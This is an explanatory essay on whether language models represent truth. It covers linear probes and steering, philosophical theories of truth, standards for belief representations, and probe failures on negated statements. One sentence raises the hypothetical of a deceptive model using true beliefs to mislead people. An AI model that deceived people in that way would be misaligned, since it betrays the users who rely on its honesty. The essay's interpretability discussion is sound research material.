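# Do Language Models Represent a Concept of Truth? Benchmark Correctness and the Notions of Truth in Human Text

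## The question and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. Several research groups have found that the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence like "The city of Paris is in France" differ in a regular way depending on whether the sentence is true. A simple formula applied to those numbers can sort true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, at least on the test sets researchers have built for this purpose.

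It is much less clear what the formula detects. Most of the true sentences in such a test set are also sentences that nearly everyone believes, that reference works repeat, and that the author of the answer key marked as correct. A signal for any of these properties would score about as well as a signal for truth. The question is therefore whether language models have a concept of truth, or only something that correlates with truth on the tests.

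### Training, layers and activations

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model works. The program splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", the token "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

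In the first phase of training, developers give the model the opening of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust its parameters slightly so that it gives that token a higher probability. This phase rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Many repetitions produce a base model. Further training, often using people's ratings of its answers, turns the base model into a chat model.

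People do not write all the text that language models train on. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that a data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from methods that rephrase web text. The opinions in rephrased text presumably still come from human authors, though the wording does not.

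An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a relatively small chat model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. Studies of truth usually use the activation at the final token of a statement, often the full stop, because attention at that point can draw on the whole statement.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard logistic form:

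p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation for one statement and μ is the average activation over the training statements. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the products. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe means adjusting w so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting w is a truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which statements labelled true separate from those labelled false.

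Success on the training statements proves very little, because a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand or so examples, even a random one. Poulis and colleagues therefore train on 70% of each dataset and test on the rest. For their city statements, that means 1,116 for training and 478 for testing.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a still simpler method. They take the difference between the average activations of the true statements and the false ones as the direction. More elaborate probes seem to gain little. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types, and the two linear classifiers fitted to the labels outperformed both the difference of averages and a small neural network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

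Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation held two numbers instead of thousands. Two true training statements have activations (2, 0) and (1, 2), and two false ones have (−2, 0) and (−1, −2). The true average is (1.5, 1) and the false average is (−1.5, −1), so subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 2). The mean μ of all four activations is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and a new activation (x, y) gets the score 3x + 2y. Four held-out statements give the following results.

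| Held-out statement | Label | Activation | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | true | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | false | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| D | false | (−1, −1) | −5 | 0.01 |

### Reading the score

With the cut at one half, the toy probe gets A and D right and B and C wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. This understates the probe's performance, because its scores do carry some information about the labels. Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. In the table, A scores above both C and D, and B scores above only D. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

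Scores on real data can be much lower than the city results. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction in the activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answers.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the order is inverted, which is more informative than a score at chance. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes separated true and false statements almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. A signal for whether the city and country belong together would produce this result.

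A high score can also come from the wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score of a classifier that receives only the text. For the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark, this classifier uses short sequences of letters and words. On statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", it reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's high score there shows almost nothing about the model. Transfer to a new subject is a much harder test. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English word translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97, which is 94% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, so spelling does not explain their result.

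### Steering

A probe shows what information can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information, as Garg notes. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. In the toy case, adding (3, 2) to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. This raises the probe's score by arithmetic alone, so researchers need to look at what the later layers do with the altered activations.

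Marks and Tegmark tried this with translations of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the difference-of-averages direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A logistic regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

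In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates true from false across many kinds of statement, yet steering along it slightly lowered the model's performance. Failed steering is hard to interpret, though. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied steering for other behaviours on 36 datasets and reports that its effects vary from one input to the next and can be the opposite of what was intended on some inputs. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's output, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents truth.

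### Theories of truth

Philosophers disagree about what truth is. On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact; on the coherence theory, it is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs (*Truth*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Pragmatist theories tie truth to inquiry and action. C. S. Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would survive endless inquiry, and William James that they are those that prove dependable and useful (*The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019).

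Deflationists think the search for the nature of truth is a mistake. In their view, calling "snow is white" true more or less just says that snow is white, and there is nothing further to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates this with two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first and physics the second, and no common ingredient makes both true. If deflationists are right, a truth direction would have to be more like a tag that the model works out separately for each subject than a detector for such an ingredient.

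Ordinary speakers may not hold any of these theories consistently. *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people who knew exactly how accurate a statement was still judged it true or false depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive. Surveys of how people use the word "true" support this in more detail. One sense that matters to people is authenticity, where "true" means sincerely said.

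### Four things a "truth" signal might track

The first candidate is the facts themselves.

The second is benchmark truth, or agreement with a test set's answer key. Poulis and colleagues define truth this way in their experiments. The definition causes no problems as long as the key matches the facts, but some keys are based on other standards. In Ying and colleagues' data, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true because it is true in the novel, and the key for ethical statements depends on what people generally recognise as ethical.

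The other two candidates are easy to run together. An aggregate of opinions is a weighted summary of what the authors of the training text held to be true. An aggregate of notions is a blend of the different things those authors meant by the word "true". The first concerns what people believe and the second what they mean. For a statement s one could write them as

opinions(s) = Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ(s)  and  notions(s) = Σₖ cₖ tₖ(s)

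In the first sum, bᵢ(s) is 1 if author i believes s and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is that author's weight. In the second sum, which runs over senses of "true", tₖ(s) is 1 if s counts as true in sense k and 0 otherwise, and cₖ is the share of the authors' uses of "true" that have that sense.

Suppose a colleague relies on an outdated notice and says in good faith that a meeting is on Tuesday. It is on Wednesday, and the other 99 people in the office know this. If everyone's opinion has equal weight, the aggregate of opinions is 0.01. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 70% of uses of "true" mean correspondence with the facts, 20% mean coherence with the speaker's evidence and 10% mean authenticity. The remark fails the first test and passes the other two, so the aggregate of notions is 0.3. This second figure would change if people in the office used the word "true" differently, even if their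 beliefs about the meeting stayed the same.

The table applies the four candidates to this remark and five other statements.

| Statement | The facts | Answer key | Aggregate of opinions | Aggregate of notions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact: "Paris is in France." | True | True | True | True |
| Popular misconception: "People use only a tenth of their brains." | False | False, if its author checked | True, if believers outweigh doubters | Mixed: false to the facts, but coherent and sincere when a believer says it |
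| True in a novel: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." | False as a report about the world | True or false, by the key's convention | False as history, true as a claim about the book | Mixed: false to the facts, but fits the story |
| Sincere mistake: "The meeting is on Tuesday." | False | False, if there is an entry at all | False | Mixed: false to the facts, but fits the speaker's evidence and is sincere |
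| Invented name: "The town of Brennoval is in Norway." | Not true; false or neither | Whatever label its author chose | Empty: nobody has a view | Not true to the facts; the other senses need a speaker who believes it |
| Disputed value claim: "Eating meat is wrong." | Depends on whether there are moral facts | Usually absent | Near the middle | Mixed: speakers differ on whether "true" applies |

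All the candidates give the same answer for the plain fact. For the misconception, opinion can differ from fact, though counting how many people hold each view may give a different result from a summary that gives more weight to reference works. In the Frodo example, the answer key can be designed to differ from the facts.

In the last row, both aggregates may be near the middle, for unrelated reasons. Opinions are divided because some authors condemn eating meat and others do not. People also have different notions of truth for moral claims. Oktar and colleagues point out that some people treat moral statements as expressions of attitude that cannot be true, while others treat them much like scientific observations. Two vegetarians can therefore agree about meat and still disagree about whether their view is "true".

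Most statements in the usual test sets belong in the first row, for good reason. Testing for accuracy, one of the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like signal, requires settled, unambiguous claims, which rules out statements such as "Humans have free will." But they note that properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners" then fit the labels as well as truth does. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data do not attempt to separate true statements from widely believed ones, or from those that educated people believe. All four candidates predict a perfect score on such data, so only the other rows can provide evidence to decide between them.

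## What would make a signal a concept of truth

Most test statements cannot separate truth from its rivals, so a signal would have to do more than classify them correctly to count as a concept of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed proposal for what else to require, though their proposal is about belief, which requires less than a concept of truth. On their account, a model has something like beliefs if it internally tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses the tag along with other information to determine its output.

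Researchers look for the tag inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes do not work on language models. An experimenter can pay people in a way that rewards honest forecasts. Under one scheme, based on the Brier score, a person who states a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming certainty. A language model cannot receive the money, and there is little reason to think it would want it. But researchers can read and alter every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a human brain.

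The proposal has four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

### Accuracy and the coincidence problem

A representation satisfies accuracy if a probe reading it gives mostly correct verdicts on claims about which the model should have true beliefs, given its training data. It fails if those verdicts are close to chance. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. If a representation were often wrong and its errors did not affect performance, calling it a belief would not help explain that performance.

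They considered a milder requirement, that the verdicts be reasonable given the text the model has seen. This would be fairer to a model trained on systematically false text, but it is much harder to test. They also did not require accuracy on every subject. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language likewise starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

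This restriction to settled cases makes some properties hard to tell apart, because settled claims also tend to be easy to look up and accepted by scientists. In the following toy test set, three properties produce the same labels.

| Statement | True | True and easily verified online | Accepted by the scientific community | Toy probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water contains hydrogen. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
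| The Moon is larger than the Earth. | No | No | No | No |
| Whales are mammals. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiders have six legs. | No | No | No | Yes |

The probe scores 75% whichever of the three columns serves as the key. Any other probe would also get the same score on all three, because accuracy depends only on the probe's verdicts and the labels, and the labels are the same in each column. For the same reason, AUROC can't distinguish the three properties, and training on any of them will produce the same weights. A thousand more statements of this kind would not help. Distinguishing the properties requires a statement on which they differ, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." Either this statement or its negation is true, but neither is easy to verify, so nobody can write the correct label.

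*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulty. Its data leave out specific people to reduce the risk that a probe picks up their beliefs, but this does not separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones.

Correct answers are also often the ones the model is most likely to give. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two properties. They trained probes on pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and always labelled the correct one as positive. They trained some probes on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and others on pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. On the same new questions, the first group did better than a baseline that ranks answers by their average log-probability, and the second group did worse.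 Probes trained only on wrong answers, labelled by which one the model gave a higher probability, still tended to select correct answers on new questions.

Steering followed the same pattern. In one model, Yu and colleagues added a fixed direction built to favour correct answers, but it favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, right or wrong.

These results count against the idea that such a direction represents correctness more than the idea that it represents belief. People who confidently give a wrong answer usually believe it, so a good belief detector should register that belief even though the answer is wrong. But the probability of an answer can also reflect what people tend to write, whether or not the model has anything like a belief about it.

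### Coherence

Coherence requires a probe's verdicts to be consistent with one another and to extend to logical combinations of sentences. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should assign about 0.1 to the negation. It should give the same answer for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author." A probe fails if its verdict depends on how a claim is phrased. Herrmann and Levinstein showed in earlier work that two well-known probing methods failed in this way on negated sentences.

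Coherence has the advantage of requiring no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. This test can also exclude a rival from the table above, because a signal for "true and easily verified online" should be low for both statements, since nobody can verify either.

Many other rivals pass. Herrmann and Levinstein mention truth in some other possible world, which is perfectly consistent and may have little to do with the actual facts. They also mention what most Westerners believe, and here the details matter. Suppose that three authors have equal weight. One believes both A and B, one believes only A, and one believes only B. Then the share who believe A is 2/3, the share who believe B is 2/3, the share who believe both is 1/3, and everyone believes at least one. These shares obey the ordinary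 rule for probabilities:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1

If every author has a consistent set of opinions, any weighted average of them obeys the probability axioms, so a signal that tracks such an average can pass a coherence test perfectly. A yes-or-no signal for majority belief can fail, because a majority can accept A and accept B but reject "A and B". A coherence test can therefore rule out the yes-or-no version of the opinion hypothesis, but not the graded version, which is more plausible.

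In practice, models are only roughly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured were rarely exactly coherent, but modest adjustments were usually enough to make them so. That may be coherent enough for Herrmann and Levinstein, who point out that people are not perfectly coherent either.

### Uniformity

To satisfy uniformity, a representation must work the same way across subjects, so that a probe developed on statements about cities can also read the model's beliefs about numbers or job applicants. A representation whose direction pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers would fail, even if separate probes perfectly sorted true statements from false ones in each subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a similar criterion called generalization. Its example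 is a probe trained on ecological statements, which should be about as accurate on geographical ones.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly when assessing a statement required recalling a fact, and failed when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. Prompting the model to judge correctness also changed the directions, and in some cases helped a probe generalise to other factual statements.

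A failure of uniformity may not show that a model lacks beliefs. People presumably check a sum and recall a capital city by different processes, but nobody concludes that they lack beliefs about one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. They defend uniformity mainly on practical grounds, because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they do not know, and so need a method that carries over to those questions. What counts as uniform can also depend on the method. For example, probes work better at later layers for logically complex sentences, but a reliable rule for choosing the layer would make the method uniform again.

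Uniformity also does little to solve the coincidence problem. Experts and ordinary people have opinions about cities, numbers and animals, so a signal for accepted opinion could be as uniform as a signal for truth.

### Use

The last standard is that the model must rely on the representation to determine what to write, as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imagined prompt in which someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it uses the representation. If the recommendation never changed under such interventions, researchers could still read the signal, but the model would not be using it.

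Actual experiments have had varied results. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along a truth direction switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" in almost all cases, except in the Qwen model family. This is narrower evidence than the umbrella case would be, because the prompt asks for a verdict on a statement and the direction might control only the choice between two words. In *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), steering along a "belief axis" in the activations a model uses to assess a problem did not change the final solutions.

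Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein note that more true beliefs would make an honest model better at informing people and a deceptive model better at misleading them.

### Applying the four standards

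Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activation: the main list of numbers that each layer receives and updates, and the output of single attention heads, the parallel units of the attention mechanism.

On accuracy, large models showed strong sensitivity to truth. On use, steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, as measured by calibrated probes and transfer between datasets. On uniformity, the directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role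 in a system, whatever the system is made of.

The uniformity condition matters because a probe fitted to many subjects at once may find a direction that works reasonably well for all of them, even if a probe fitted to one subject would not work on another. We can read a model's beliefs on a new subject only if the direction also works beyond the subjects in the training data, however diverse these are.

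The coincidence problem also remains even if a signal does well on all four standards. A model could compute what experts would say about any claim and base its answers on the result. Its signal would be accurate on settled questions, cover all subjects, and be about as coherent as expert opinion. Steering the signal would change the model's answers.

### The case for studying behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes cannot distinguish belief from other states that guide action. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that the client is innocent. This acceptance may guide what the lawyer says, cover many subjects and fit with other claims, so it could satisfy standards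 meant for belief.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. A lawyer may stop treating a client as innocent when the trial ends, without having learned anything new. A probe trained on isolated statements gives no information about this difference. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training, instructions, prompt type, available tools and earlier conversation, and observing how its behaviour changes.

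They support this with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish use electric fields to locate objects, and researchers had studied their responses to signals applied across the whole body. The researchers realised that prey produces much more local signals only after observing how the fish caught it. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

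The disagreement with Herrmann and Levinstein is partly one of emphasis, because their standard of use already concerns behaviour. But they also argued that models' behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs on its own, because models only output text and do not plan for the long term. That argument has become less convincing now that models can run code and send emails.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a behavioural test of use that requires no access to activations. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked it to choose an action. They then checked two conditions. The chosen actions should shift systematically as the stated probability rises. And the stated probability should contain everything the model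 knows about the disease that affects its choice. In symbols, with a for the action, θ for whether the patient is ill and p for the stated probability, the second condition is

a ⊥ θ | p

which means that, among patients with the same p, the action carries no further information about who is ill.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and orders a further test for 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the others, the stated probability was right on average, since 30 of the 100 were ill. But the model's choices distinguished between patients to whom it had assigned the same risk, so it must have had information that it left out of its answer. It therefore fails the condition that a model's choices should carry no information about the outcome beyond its stated probability. Meeting that condition is not enough, because a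 model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would also meet it, though it would fail the condition that actions shift with the probability.

Yamin and colleagues found that, across four medical settings, the models' decisions reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a related test, which checks whether a single hidden number is enough to reconstruct a model's various answers and decisions on a question. The tasks were screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Probabilities that the models stated in words were fairly good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models.

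This makes it more plausible that capable models have states that work like beliefs, but it does not settle whether those states follow the facts or accepted opinion. The medical test comes closest to doing so because it compares decisions with who was actually ill, but a model could do well on it by applying the consensus of medical textbooks.

### From belief to the concept of truth

A creature can presumably have beliefs without a concept of truth. A dog that runs to its bowl may believe there is food in it without having any idea that beliefs can be true or false. Similarly, a model could tag "Paris is in France", use the tag when answering questions about travel, and never represent truth as a property of statements. Researchers call the tag "true", but it might only determine which sentences guide the output.

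Having a concept of truth involves at least knowing that "p" and "p is true" are either both true or both false, leaving aside sentences that refer to themselves. A simple test compares a probe's scores for "Paris is in France" and "It is true that Paris is in France", but a model could pass by ignoring the words "It is true that". A harder test uses sentences like "What Maria said is true", where the claim appears elsewhere. Given that sentence and the information that Maria said the shop is closed on Mondays, the model should infer that the shop is closed on Mondays. If it learns instead that the shop was open on a Monday, it should infer that what Maria said is not true.

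This equivalence also helps to identify an aggregate of notions. A colleague might sincerely say that the meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Wednesday. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is false and does not contain the word "true", so it should score close to 0 however people use that word. With the invented figures from the earlier example, an aggregate of notions gives a score of 0.3 to the claim that the colleague's remark is "true". A consistent gap of this kind would suggest that the model has learned a blend of meanings. An aggregate of opinions should produce no such gap, at least among people who use "true" in the factual sense, because anyone who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday also believes that the remark is true.

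A concept of truth should also allow for everyone being wrong. "Everyone believes that the well is safe, and it is not" describes a possible situation, but it would be a contradiction if "true" meant "believed by everyone".

Models can distinguish a character's belief from reality in simple stories, such as one where Anna thinks a red cup is blue. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examined how three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters do this. They seem to store the believed colour and the real colour in the same format, while a separate mechanism selects which one to give as the answer. When researchers swapped the stored component between questions about belief and questions about reality, the model's answer moved 87% to 95% of the way to the answer the swap should produce.

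That is part of what the concept requires, but the story states the cup's colour, so the model only has to work out which of two given values the question is about. A more telling test would be a story in which everyone agrees that the well is safe, and the model has to infer from laboratory readings that they are all mistaken.

Wording can also affect how models deal with mistaken beliefs. Earlier work had suggested that even capable models are bad at acknowledging that a user holds a false belief. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested 9 models with 18 expressions of belief and knowledge, and found that this weakness shrinks or disappears with some phrasings. Success or failure with one phrasing is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can tell belief from fact.

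Belief also has a special connection to truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that many mental representations are not beliefs, and that a belief is defective if it is not true. There is nothing wrong with imagining something false, but someone who learns that a belief is false has a reason to give it up. A model that withdraws its own mistaken answers does something similar. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models retracted an answer only when a signal in their activations marked it as incorrect, and steering this signal changed whether they retracted. This signal applies to the model's own answer, which makes it closer to a judgement of truth than a signal that classifies isolated sentences. But it often disagreed with what the model appeared to know when asked simple factual questions.

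None of these abilities requires a model to disagree with popular opinion about the real world. A person who had learned everything from one encyclopaedia could understand that it might contain errors and still agree with all of it for lack of other evidence. A model trained on human text may be in a similar position, and a signal that follows the consensus on every real-world claim would then reflect the model's evidence more than its concepts.

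## True and false statements about cities

Researchers can use sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" to test whether a probe responds to something simpler than truth, such as words that often occur together, text to which the model assigns high probability, or the absence of the word "not". They can separate these properties from truth by rewording the sentences while keeping the facts the same. However, such sentences cannot separate truth from accepted belief.

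### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark studied three sizes of Llama 2, an older model family, using sentences that later studies still reuse. They took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false sentence about which country each city is in. They chose the countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Other datasets contain translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers written as words, and negated versions of the city and translation statements. They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" dataset, each statement is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the combined sentence is true half of the time.

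Before fitting probes, *The Geometry of Truth* looked for the activations that influence whether a model calls a statement true or false. It gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". It then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this run into the first one, one at a time. The model's answer changed most when the copied activations came from the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent its truth, since the model has processed the whole claim by then but is not yet producing an answer.

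In symbols, their difference-of-averages probe is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false training statements, and x is the centred activation of a new statement. If the new statement comes from the same dataset as the training statements, they use θ · Σ⁻¹x instead, where Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. This separates true statements from false ones better, but θ remains their candidate for the direction the model uses.

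A simple example shows why the best direction for sorting may not be the one the model uses. Suppose an activation is (t + f, f), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that averages zero in both groups. The difference of averages is (2, 0), and adding it to a false statement's activation raises t from −1 to 1 without changing f. A probe sorts better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves only t. But adding (1, −1) to the activation lowers f by 1 as well as raising t. This may be why logistic regression steered the 13-billion-parameter model so weakly, even though it classified the statements about as well.

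### Transfer, probability and steering

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, so they could not have relied on a signal specific to numbers. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, grouped number comparisons by surface features such as the word "eighty". True and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

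Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes simply detected probable text. The correlation between truth and the log-probability the largest model assigned to the text was 0.85 for plain city statements and 0.95 for plain translations, but −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable endings in non-factual text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict, so the truth probes used something besides probability.

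In the steering experiment, adding the direction from city statements and their negations to false translations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The score comes from the formula

effect = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

where D is the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. D⁺ is its average for true statements, D⁻ its average for false ones, and D* its average for false ones after steering. If these were 0.8, −0.6 and 0.59, the effect would be 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. Subtracting the same direction from the activations of true translations scored 0.97, so the model labelled them FALSE almost as confidently as it labelled real falsehoods. A direction learned from geography thus controlled the model's verdicts on vocabulary.

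The control condition makes this less conclusive. A direction derived from the probable and improbable endings scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability closely match in the plain translations. Steering negated translations would have been a harder test, because truth and probability conflict in them.

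### The failure on negated statements

Earlier in 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook. Their 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained the network on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, generally with good results.

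*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reproduced this with a 33-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives the accuracy for scientific facts at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
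|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A probe that ignored "not" would score about 0.18 on negated facts at layer 56, the reverse of its accuracy on the plain versions. The actual score was 0.37, which suggests that negation affected the probe's classifications, but not enough to make most of them correct. The last column is stronger evidence against the probes, because these had trained on the plain versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, and were still only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones.

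Marks and Tegmark suggested one such feature, a close association between two things, such as Beijing and China. This association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negated statements like "Beijing is not in China". Training a probe on both kinds of statement should stop it from relying on the association, and they found that this training improved transfer.

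### A general direction and a polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a simple model of the activations:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

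The model accounts for the failures. The difference between the average true and false activations is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If a probe learns its direction from plain statements, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe transfers to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and ranks false ones above true ones on average if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, the average gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is zero. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

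Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from statements on six subjects. On subjects left out of training, t_G classified both plain and negated statements well, while t_P was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. A classifier built around t_G reached 94% accuracy on new subjects, but only 75% on statements containing "and" or "or". After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. The model must therefore also represent something specific to cities that correlates with truth.

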